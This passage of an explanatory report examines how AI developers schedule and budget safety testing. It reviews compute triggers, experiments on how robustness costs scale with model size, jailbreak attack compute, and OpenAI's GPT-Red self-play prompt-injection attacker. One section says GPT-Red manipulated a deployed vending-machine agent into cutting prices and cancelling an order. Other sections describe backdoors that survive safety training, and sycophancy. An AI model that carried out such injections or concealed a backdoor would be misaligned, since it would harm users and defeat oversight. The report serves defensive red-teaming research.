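Anthropic did not explain why it chose a fourfold interval. It said only that the interval had to be smaller than the sixfold buffer, which would also allow a threefold or fivefold rule. OpenAI and DeepMind did not derive their numbers either, and the three companies chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold intervals for much the same purpose. The numbers look like compromises between the cost of testing and the risk of missing something.

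Any fixed multiple also assumes that dangerous abilities develop gradually. Anthropic said in 2024 that it relied on rough predictions for its buffer because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and that it might need quantitative predictions in the future. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected that OpenAI's plan to learn from gradual deployment might fail in the most dangerous situations, when something changes abruptly. Shorter intervals between tests would limit how far a model could go beyond a sudden change before it was tested again, but they would not predict the change.

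One alternative is to test more often as training proceeds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 16 times the effective compute of the last one it tested. If effective compute accumulates at a steady rate, the fourfold trigger comes a quarter of the way through the run and the next one comes at the end. The rule then triggers no tests during the last three-quarters of the run, when the model is most capable, until training ends.

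Testing after equal amounts of compute would avoid this, but the number of rounds would grow in proportion to compute. A developer who tested after every additional 10^25 FLOP would need 99 rounds between 10^25 and 10^27. Anthropic's 2024 policy set a target of one month for each full assessment, and at that pace one team would need more than eight years. Mid-run tests are also harder to interpret, because the model has not yet had all the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities. Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning for these tests, which adds to their cost.

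It is more practical to shorten the interval between tests as a model approaches a dangerous level. In 2023 Anthropic suggested that higher risk levels might call for tests at every doubling. Under the later rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold rise if a model was just below a threshold. Shorter intervals add tests where the results are most likely to change a decision. Starting with simpler tests also helps. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could begin with a multiple-choice test and run more thorough ones only if the model did well.

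### Compute as a measure of capability and risk

A trigger based on compute works only if compute tracks what a model can do. Raw training compute does not account for algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with the same number of operations two years later has nine times the effective compute, yet a rule based on raw compute would not require a new test. Effective compute includes these efficiency gains, as far as the developer can estimate them.

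Neither measure captures the effect of giving a finished model more inference compute. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a higher token limit alone let the best models complete much longer tasks. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a hypothetical case where its testers discover a much better way to prompt a model and conclude that the next model will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months. Such a discovery would not trigger tests under a rule that counted only training compute.

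Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a similar problem. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability from a small training run. A performance-based measure of effective compute should reflect at least part of this gain, but counting the new run's operations would not. The 2023 forum post's broader count would include the compute used to train the stronger model, but only if the developer knows where all the new model's training data came from.

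Even a good measure of general ability can miss a particular danger. OpenAI noted in 2023 that abilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate, so it assessed each category of risk separately. A weighted average across coding and science could rise slowly while one dangerous skill improves quickly. Risk also depends on who can use a model and what safeguards it has, which measures of compute do not capture.

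Compute is a practical trigger because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, early enough to reserve testers' time and prepare safeguards. Outsiders can make their own estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. Compute also doesn't depend on test results, which can be misleading if a model hides an ability.

Effective compute lacks some of these advantages but tracks capability more closely. The developer can forecast it before training but has to measure the model's performance to confirm the forecast. Outsiders cannot check the result without the developer's baseline curve. Two companies with different baselines or datasets may also get different results for the same model, so a fourfold rise at one may not be comparable to a fourfold rise at the other.

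These weaknesses matter less when compute is only one of several triggers. A false alarm leads to only one unnecessary round of tests, and a calendar deadline or a rule about algorithmic breakthroughs can prompt some of the tests that a compute trigger would miss. Compute is a worse guide to how large each round should be than to when to run one. A new prompting method can let a model complete longer tasks, which makes it much more expensive to test, without any change in its training compute.

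## Experiments on how the cost of robustness changes with model size

To decide how large a round of tests should be, a developer would need to know how the cost of finding and fixing failures changes as models grow. Experiments since 2022 have measured parts of this relationship, most of them comparing models by their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The experiments measure how hard a model is to attack, or how much it costs to make it resist attacks. Neither measure is quite the same as the cost of a thorough search for failures.

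### Human attackers in 2022

Anthropic ran an early experiment with people as the attackers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The workers chatted with an AI assistant, tried to make it say something harmful, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. They did not know which model they were attacking. Each size came in four versions:

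- a plain language model
- the same model with a long prompt that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless
- the prompted model with a filter that generated 16 answers and kept the two least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer

The models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew. The other three versions showed no trend with size. The filtered models were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers.

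Size therefore helped only in combination with one kind of training, and the evidence comes from just three model sizes. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on how skilled those people were. Ganguli and colleagues reported average scores rather than the number of attempts needed to find a failure, so their results don't give a scaling exponent for testing.

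Anthropic paid most of the workers in the study between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, 38,961 conversations would cost about $58,000 to $74,000. The pay did not depend on the size of the model, so workers would cost more for a larger model only if they needed more conversations to find its failures.

Later work has not found a general link between size and safety. Canale cites a benchmark in which resistance to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and concludes that how a developer trains a model for safety matters more than scale alone.

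### Attack and defence compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured effort in FLOP instead of conversations. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned most of these models into classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether or not an email is spam. An attack counted as successful if the model classified a text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Even the smallest models were accurate on most of these tasks without an attack, so the researchers could compare models that differed in size by more than a thousandfold.

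Before adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film review classification, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Increasing attack compute had a much more consistent effect than increasing model size, raising the attack's success rate at every size.

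The researchers defended the models in these experiments with adversarial training. They attacked a model, added the attacked examples to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become as robust as smaller ones, but each round took more compute, and they used more compute in total.

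Howe and colleagues then estimated, for each model size, how much compute an attacker needed for a 2 percent success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. Doubling the defender's compute always less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If, for illustration, the attacker's required compute grew as the square root of the defender's, the attacker would need only 41 percent more when the defender doubled its compute. If both doubled their compute, the attacker would have more than it needed and would succeed more often.

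So at a fixed model size, the attacker benefits when both sides use more compute. Across model sizes, the trend favoured the defender. When the researchers measured attack and defence compute as shares of pretraining compute, adversarial training tended to increase the compute needed for an attack more on larger models. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it, but the experiments were far from that point. On the spam task, attacking one example took roughly a hundred-millionth to a millionth of pretraining compute, while the defence took roughly a ten-thousandth to a hundredth.

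The defence also worked best against attacks like those used in training. Larger models resisted slightly changed attacks better than small ones did, but models of every size failed to reliably resist attacks that changed more. A developer who runs more of the same automated attack each year could therefore leave a model open to new attacks, whatever share of training compute those runs use.

### The burden formula

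Canale proposed a common way to describe such results. The alignment burden, B, is the effort needed to bring a model of size N to a set safety target, such as an attack success rate below 10 percent. The hypothesis is that

B(N) = a × N^α

where a is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Each risk has its own values of a and α, which also depend on the safety method and on the test. N can stand for parameters, training compute or a capability score, though Canale's own experiments use parameters.

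There are three ways to measure the burden:

- Failures found: the number of distinct failures that a fixed red-teaming procedure finds with a fixed budget.
- Effort to target: the amount of safety training, in examples or compute, that brings the failure rate below the target.
- Capability cost: the general ability that a model loses when safety training brings it to the target.

Different measures of the cost of robustness can give different results. A weak red team finds few failures in any model, a poor training method makes every correction seem to take a lot of resources, and a narrow set of capability tests can miss capabilities the model has lost.

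Of the three, the first counts what testing finds on a fixed budget and the other two concern the resources needed to fix a model, so none is itself a testing budget. To plan one, a developer would need to know how many attempts it takes to find, say, 90 percent of a model's failures, and how that number changes with model size. One part of Canale's proposed protocol comes close to measuring this: researchers would plant known failures in models of every size and record what fraction the testers detect. Neither of Canale's two experiments included this step.

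Whether a given α is good news depends on the budget available. If the budget grows as N^β, the share of it that the burden takes up changes as

N^α / N^β = N^(α − β)

The share falls if α is below β and rises if α is above it, so β is the break-even exponent. Canale generally uses a budget proportional to N, so β is 1. If the budget is fixed, β is 0, and any burden that grows at all will eventually exceed the budget.

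The first measure counts failures but leaves out the cost of fixing each one. If the number of failures grows as N^0.5 and the cost of each fix grows in proportion to N, the total cost grows as N^1.5. The exponent to compare with β is therefore the sum of the two.

### The exponent of 0.60

After preregistering the analysis, Canale first applied the formula to data released by Howe and colleagues. The main analysis used the spam task and eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice. Canale measured the burden as the compute used for adversarial training, including the search for successful attacks, until the attack success rate fell to 10 percent or less and stayed there at the next check. The model's accuracy on ordinary texts also had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

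All 16 runs reached the target. The defence compute they needed grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest and needed about 33 times the defence compute. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute was proportional to size. Defence compute therefore fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to about 0.03 percent for the largest.

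Howe and colleagues described larger models as less compute-efficient to defend, while Canale concluded from the same data that scaling helps. Both are correct, because defending the larger models took more FLOP in total but a smaller share of their training compute. A developer who budgeted a fixed amount of compute for defense would run short as models grew, while one who budgeted a fixed share of training compute would leave more and more of that budget unused.

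The exponent stayed well below 1 when Canale changed the target or the task. It was 0.58 with a target of 5 percent and 0.47 with a target of 20 percent. On three other classification tasks it was 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, although the interval for the last was too wide for a firm conclusion.

A bigger concern is that the training procedure changed with model size. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds of adversarial training for the smallest model and only five for the largest. The attacks used in training also became stronger more slowly for the small models, which probably made those models appear to need more compute to defend than they did. If so, the true exponent is higher than 0.60. The four smallest models shared one procedure, but their estimated exponent was 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the true exponent is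 above 0.60.

The result also depends on the attack used in training. When the researchers trained the classifiers against a weaker attack and tested them with the stronger one, no model of any size reached the 10 percent target. That leaves no exponent to estimate, and a bigger budget for the same training might not have helped.

### Corrections to the Qwen models

Canale's second experiment was a pilot on larger models and on risks closer to those of AI assistants. It used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Canale trained a small add-on instead of retraining a whole model, and counted the examples needed to reach a target. The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to the model's size, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus one.

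The pilot covered four risks:

- Truthfulness: the model had to choose a false answer no more than 10 percent of the time.
- Stated dispositions: the model answered questions about matters such as seeking power or accepting correction, and had to give the risky answer no more than 5 percent of the time.
- Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view a user has expressed: the model's answer could match the user's view no more than 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent was the reference level.
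- A planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger: it could appear no more than 10 percent of the time when the trigger was present.

The table gives the exponents for compute. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals because they allow for several comparisons at once.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
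| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – |

Under Canale's preregistered rule, truthfulness and dispositions count as cases where scaling helps, and the other results are undetermined. The sycophancy estimate depended partly on one unusual run at 72 billion parameters. Two more runs at that size lowered the estimate to 0.83, but its interval still included 1.

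The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because the largest model started close to the target. Before any correction, it gave false answers 12 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the smallest model. In a later check, Canale instead set each model's target at half its own starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09, measured by a comparable method, to 0.57. The dispositions result hardly changed in the same check because those models had all started at similar rates.

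How often a failure occurs is also a poor guide to how many examples are needed to fix it. The untrained models matched the user's view 61 percent of the time at the smallest size and 96 percent at the largest, but the 14-billion and 32-billion models needed fewer examples than the smaller ones to meet the sycophancy target.

The backdoor result is the most relevant to red-teaming. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size tested, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. When it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many, at four of the five sizes. Finding such triggers is a red team's job, and the experiment did not measure how much work that search would take. The backdoor may also have been unusually persistent because it was in a separate, frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract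 but not edit.

The pilot's measure of burden counts only training, so it also leaves out the computing used for other testing. In models with 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45 to 71 percent of the computing time. Canale notes that the total resources needed to secure a model include those used to discover failures and check the corrections.

Canale repeated the truthfulness and dispositions tests on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found exponents of −0.53 and 0.30, respectively. Both again counted as cases where scaling helps. But the dispositions result depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during the correction to reach the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval that included 1.

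### From parameters to training compute

To compare these results with a budget tied to training compute, one has to convert parameters into compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where D is the number of tokens in the training data. If a developer increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, which earlier research found to be the most efficient use of compute, training compute C grows as N². Parameters then grow as the square root of compute:

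N ∝ C^0.5

Putting this into the result for the spam classifiers gives

B ∝ N^0.60 ∝ (C^0.5)^0.60 = C^0.30

If training compute rises 100-fold, parameters rise tenfold and the compute needed for defence rises about fourfold, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6-fold to sixfold. The next table shows how much the choice of budget rule matters when a model becomes ten times larger and the compute needed for its defence follows the central estimate.

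| Budget | Break-even exponent for N | Change in the share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 0 | 4 times as large |
| Fixed share of training compute, same data at every size | 1 | 0.4 times as large |
| Fixed share of training compute, data grows with size | 2 | 0.04 times as large |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year. At that rate, with an exponent of 0.30, defence compute would grow by about 62 percent a year, but its cost in dollars would grow by only about 9 percent because chips also improve. On this evidence alone, a fixed share of training compute would be far more than a developer needed for adversarial training.

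Compute for testing could grow faster than compute for defence, even if the number of tests stayed the same. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count, N, for each token. If testers run the same number of tests, of the same length, on every model, their inference compute grows as N, or as C^0.5, where C is training compute. A 100-fold rise in training compute then requires ten times as much compute for testing. In the spam experiment, compute for defence grew more slowly than that because larger models needed fewer training examples. Larger models may not bring a comparable saving in the search for failures, and the longer agent tasks that AISI studied would increase testing compute further.

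The conversion is uncertain because the Pythia models all used the same amount of data, so the experiment did not measure what happens when data and size grow together. Howe and colleagues suspected that the huge Qwen2.5 training set, much of it written by larger models, had already made the small Qwen2.5 models robust on simple tasks. If developers put more of their extra compute into data than into parameters, N grows more slowly than C^0.5, and the formula would give an exponent below 0.30, but only if the additional data did not itself change the cost of defence.

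### Extrapolating to frontier assistants

The largest classifier in Canale's first analysis had 2.6 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion would be nearly 400 times larger. The measured interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. That increase in size would multiply the cost of defence by about 12 at the low end of the interval and about 100 at the high end. Even if the power law held perfectly, the estimated cost would be uncertain by a factor of more than eight.

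Frontier assistants also do a different job from a spam classifier, which makes one choice between two answers that anyone can check. An assistant writes long answers or carries out multi-step tasks, and it can fail in many ways. The classifiers faced the same family of attacks in training and in testing, whereas an assistant's users can try anything. Canale's Qwen experiments covered more kinds of failure but still used questions with two possible answers, so some of the improvement may have come from the models learning the format.

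Estimates from small models are also suspect for a mathematical reason. Suppose the total burden is the sum of several risks, each with its own fixed exponent. The total's exponent at any size is the average of the separate exponents, weighted by each risk's contribution. As the model grows, the risks with the highest exponents contribute a larger share, so the average rises. Canale proves that a straight line fitted to small models on a logarithmic scale will then underestimate the burden of every larger model, unless all the exponents are equal.

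A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Let n be a model's size relative to the smallest one tested, and let the cost be

99 × n^0.3 + n^1.2

The first term covers common failures that get relatively easier to fix as models grow. The second covers a rare kind that gets relatively harder to fix and accounts for only 1 percent of the smallest model's cost. The total cost is 100 for the smallest model and about 645 for one 100 times as large. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.40, which suggests that scaling helps. For a model 10,000 times as large as the smallest, the power law predicts a cost of about 4,200, but the formula gives about 65,000, more than 15 times as much.

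The Qwen results show signs of this pattern. For dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 across all sizes but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and a curved fit gave 0.99 for the largest model. For truthfulness, the curved fit gave 1.15 for the largest model, though with a very wide interval. Canale did not plan these checks in advance, and they rest on few models, but they give reason to doubt that the average exponent applies to the largest models.

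The proof assumes that the costs of different risks add up and that each follows its own power law. In the pilot, training a model to be truthful also made it give fewer risky answers about its dispositions, so the two costs overlapped. If the fastest-growing failures level off or disappear in larger models, an estimate from small models could be too high instead. But if a developer has failed to detect a risk, the estimate omits its cost, and undetected risks may well grow fastest.

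This is a reason not to base a testing budget on a low exponent that is chosen once and never revised. A developer could measure the burden again at each new model size, separately for each risk, and give more weight to the latest change than to the average over all sizes. These measurements would themselves cost money. Canale calculates that estimating an exponent to within 0.1 takes at least five to eight model sizes and a measurement at each one accurate to about 11 to 19 percent.

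### Counting the attacker's compute

Developers usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries, but one query can require far more computation than another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the computing operations each attack used. They included running the target model, any calculations used to improve the attack, any second model that helped the attacker, and the model that judged whether the attack succeeded. They plotted the success rate against this total and recorded how much compute each attack needed to succeed in half the test cases.

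These experiments used chat models, unlike the earlier ones on classifiers. The table shows the compute per test case, in trillions of FLOP, for three attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Intermediate | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Cheapest | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

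The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the form of Canale's formula, the cost of the most expensive attack grew roughly as N^1.1, and the costs of the other two as N^0.3 to N^0.4. These figures are rough because they come from only three model sizes, but they show that exponents can differ widely between attacks on the same model family. An attacker can choose the cheapest attack, which still succeeded against the largest model in 94 percent of cases with ten attempts. The most expensive attack succeeded in 73 percent.

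The low-compute attack exposes failures in both models. A tester who ran only the high-compute attack would instead conclude that the larger model was much safer and that testing it required a much larger budget. Extra compute would be more useful for finding failures that low-compute attacks miss, or for showing that a corrected model no longer fails.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted compute. A model 15 times as large takes up to 15 times as much compute to query, so most of the 20-fold rise may reflect the compute per attempt rather than the number of attempts. The judge had 8 billion parameters regardless of the target's size, and it read about 2,000 tokens per answer. By the paper's formula, judging an answer from even the largest of these Qwen2.5 models takes several times as much compute as producing it. Automated testers also need compute for judging,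 so the total for a round depends on the judge they choose as well as the model they test.

The compute needed for an attack can also depend on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on one with 8 billion, where 15 percent of the test cases succeeded. This rate levelled off instead of rising steadily with more compute, so the small model was only a partial substitute for the large one. However, the attacker did most of the work on the small model, which takes less compute to run.

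Training stages had a larger effect than model size in some comparisons. The researchers tested four versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The attack that required the least compute needed 9.2 trillion FLOP to succeed in half the cases against the base model, and 52.4 trillion after the model was trained on example answers. This nearly sixfold rise was twice the increase from making Qwen2.5 about 15 times as large. Two further stages then roughly halved the compute needed, to 25.7 trillion FLOP. A rule that sets the testing budget by parameters or pretraining compute would give all four versions the same budget.

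Results also differed by type of harm. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the attack that used the least compute needed about five times as much to reach 50 percent success for harassment as for cybercrime. The same safety training raised the success rate of the most compute-intensive attack within ten attempts from 36 percent to 67 percent. The researchers attribute this increase to training on attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the text that the compute-intensive attack produces. Their tests stopped at ten attempts and 8 billion parameters, and none of the three attacks adapted to the model's particular defences. A stronger attacker would probably have needed less compute than these attacks did.

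## Testers weaker than the model: the capability-gap study and OpenAI's GPT-Red

Most of the experiments on model size kept the attack fixed while the target grew. Testers can also improve, which changes how much they can find on a given budget. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, 2025) measured how attack success depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the tester and the model under test. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained specifically to attack other models.

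### The capability-gap study

Panfilov tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs of language models that varied in family, size and ability. The attackers used jailbreak methods that imitate a human red-teamer, and an attack succeeded if the target answered a harmful request. Panfilov measured general ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

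More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov used these results to derive a curve that predicts the success rate against a given target from the capability gap between attacker and target.

An attack success rate therefore depends on both the tester model and the model it attacks. If a developer reports a rate of 5 percent without describing the tester, readers cannot tell whether the model is robust or the tester is weak.

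The evidence is stronger for the effect of the attacker's capability than for the effect of the target's. When different attackers face the same target, its safety training stays constant, so it cannot explain why some attackers do better. But more capable targets may also have had more safety training, which could explain why they are harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a single training stage could raise the compute needed for an attack nearly sixfold without changing the model's size.

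Attackers' success also correlated with their scores on the social-science questions in MMLU-Pro. Panfilov concludes that developers need to measure and control how well their models can persuade and manipulate, because these abilities could make the models effective attackers. The finding also matters when developers choose an automated tester, since two models with equal overall scores may differ in the skills required for red-teaming.

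### Why more hours from the same tester may find little

A simple formula shows what a curve of this kind means for a testing budget. Let a be the attacker's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly, and t the target's. A model that gets 60 percent right has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Suppose that

odds of a successful attack = (a / t)^2

The exponent of 2 and the 50 percent success rate for evenly matched models are both invented. In the table, the attacker's benchmark score stays at 60 percent while its targets improve. The last column shows how many rounds of testing the attacker would need to succeed in half the test cases if each round were an independent attempt with the same chance of success.

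| Target's benchmark score | Success rate in one round | Rounds needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 12% | about 5 |
| 90% | 2.7% | about 25 |
| 95% | 0.6% | about 112 |

A team that needed one week for the evenly matched model would need about 25 weeks for the target with a score of 90 percent. If the team switched to an attacker that also scored 90 percent, it would need one week again.

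Even 25 weeks is optimistic, because it assumes that the tester can cause every failure with enough tries. At the other extreme, the tester can cause failures in 2.7 percent of the test cases and lacks the skill for the rest, so extra weeks find nothing new. Real testers are probably somewhere in between, since they learn from failed attempts but also run out of ideas.

The formula is also too sensitive to benchmark errors for such a curve to set a precise budget. If the target's true score is 92 percent instead of 90, the number of rounds rises from about 25 to about 41. Small errors matter most near the top of the scale, where the newest models score.

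The gap can also change while the target stays the same. A model that resisted every attacker available at its release may fail against an attacker built a year later. The model's training compute hasn't changed, so a rule that sets the testing budget by that compute gives no reason to test the model again.

### Applying the curve to people

Panfilov's study suggests that people may become ineffective red-teamers as models improve, because human ability stays roughly fixed. Many developers still rely on human experts, and paying for more of their hours would then become a poor investment.

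The study did not test this directly. All the attackers were language models, and their ability varied from pair to pair. Panfilov could only estimate where people belong on the same scale and read the prediction for them from the curve.

A person's place on the scale may not mean the same thing as a model's. Few people could answer hard questions in every subject that MMLU-Pro covers, and a skilled red-teamer doesn't need to. People can spend weeks on one target, share what they learn and consult reference works. They can also use AI models to write and test their attacks, in which case the tester's ability is that of the person and the tools together, and rises as the tools improve. Human skill also varies widely. A few prolific workers dominated Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, and an average for "humans" would be a poor measure of the best ones.

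OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about human red-teamers, from a competition in which they attacked AI agents. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, was given the same scenarios and asked for one attack in each, without trying anything on the target first. It did about as well as the human competitors, so human red-teamers were no longer clearly ahead of a general-purpose model, even with those limits on the model.

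The researchers later replayed the human attacks against the newer GPT-5.6, and after the researchers corrected one grading error, none of the attacks counted as successful. But the competitors had written those attacks for older models, so the replay doesn't show whether the same people could have succeeded with new attacks on GPT-5.6.

The prediction about people is therefore plausible but unproven. It is most convincing for testers who work alone, with a fixed set of methods and a few days per model.

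### How GPT-Red learns to attack

The alternative to buying more hours from the same tester is to improve the tester. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier automated testers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. This made automated testers difficult to improve.

GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants to make a model act against the wishes of its developer or user. An indirect injection appears in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. A direct injection appears in a message to the model and conflicts with instructions that should take priority.

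OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which two players improve by competing with each other. Programs have learned board games in this way. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The system selects a task, a defender model to carry it out, and the one part of the material that the attacker may change.
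2. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak private data. It tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the task.
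5. The system updates both models according to their rewards.

Defenders have to finish their tasks because they could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing. As they improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared this method with using an attacker that did not learn. Defenders improved fastest and became most robust when the attacker trained alongside them. Letting the fixed attacker refine its attacks helped less. Later versions of the self-play attacker were also better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including old ones.

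An attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many models at once. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker was finding weaknesses specific to each model. A developer who tests a new model only by replaying attacks from an earlier one would miss weaknesses specific to the new model.

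### Three ways to scale a tester

Wallace and colleagues increased the inference compute that the attacker could use, the variety of its practice environments, and the compute for its training.

GPT-Red can use inference compute to query the defender many times before submitting an attack and to write programs that test many variations. The researchers measured the benefit with a different model that they had not trained for this purpose. More queries led to more successes whether the model made independent attempts or learned from each reply. For the same number of queries, learning from replies worked better, especially when there were many queries. The effect of a query cap therefore depends on how testers use their queries. The rule of three does not apply to attempts that learn from earlier replies, so if this more effective method finds no failures, the result gives no simple bound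 on the failure rate.

OpenAI made most of the practice environments by converting tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities, including web research, email and calendar services, programming, and tasks that involve images. When it adds a new kind of task to train its next product, it can convert that one too, so the set of test environments can grow with what the model is learning to do. This addresses part of the problem that more capable models have more abilities to check, but it does not cover uses that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

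**Training compute.** The researchers trained the finished GPT-5.5 further with a very large run of reinforcement learning. They included some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks so that the model would keep its general abilities.

### Results against people and against GPT-5.5

The main comparison used an internal copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

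GPT-5.5 did much better when the researchers let it query the target before submitting an attack than it had with a single blind attempt, but it still did worse than GPT-Red. GPT-5.5's improvement came from inference compute alone, while GPT-Red's advantage over it came with extra training.

The gap between 84 and 13 percent doesn't show how much more testing a dollar buys, because OpenAI doesn't say what either side's attempts cost, and the 84 percent doesn't account for the cost of training GPT-Red. The target was also several versions old. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

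Another test bears more directly on the value of extra hours. The researchers gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and the same ten tasks, each of which required making a programming agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. Each attacker worked through the tasks three times, carrying lessons from one task to the next, and the researchers tracked successes against tokens used. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

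A developer who saw only GPT-5.5's results might have concluded from its lack of progress that the agent had few failures left, and giving it more tokens would have seemed to confirm this. Such a stall would be expected if some failures are beyond a tester's skill, although ten tasks and three runs are a small sample.

GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 because it was trained to attack, and the capability gap doesn't explain the difference. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so the two should have similar general ability, and a curve based on benchmark scores would predict similar success for both. GPT-5.5 also stalled even though it was almost certainly more capable overall than GPT-5.4 mini, a small version of an earlier model. A gap in general benchmark scores can therefore be a sign that a tester is too weak, but closing the gap doesn't guarantee that the tester is good enough.

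GPT-Red also worked against a deployed AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, but GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of how it worked, as a real attacker would.

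### A tester goes out of date

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red on several previous models. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model release. In the competition scenarios, it dropped below 4 percent for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reports that only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on the Sol version of GPT-5.6.

The 0.05 percent success rate is good news about the defence, but it makes GPT-Red much less useful as a tester. GPT-Red needs about 2,000 attempts on average to find one failure, and the remaining failures may be of kinds that its attacks rarely target. Wallace and colleagues plan to train stronger attackers against the more robust models, and expect each generation of defenders to help train the next generation of attackers.

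The fall in GPT-Red's success looks like the drop in the capability-gap study, but it has at least two possible causes. GPT-5.6 came after the model GPT-Red was based on, so it was probably more capable. It had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks. To separate these causes, the researchers would need to test a version of GPT-5.6 without that training, or build a new attacker from GPT-5.6 and see how much of the success returned, but they report neither experiment.

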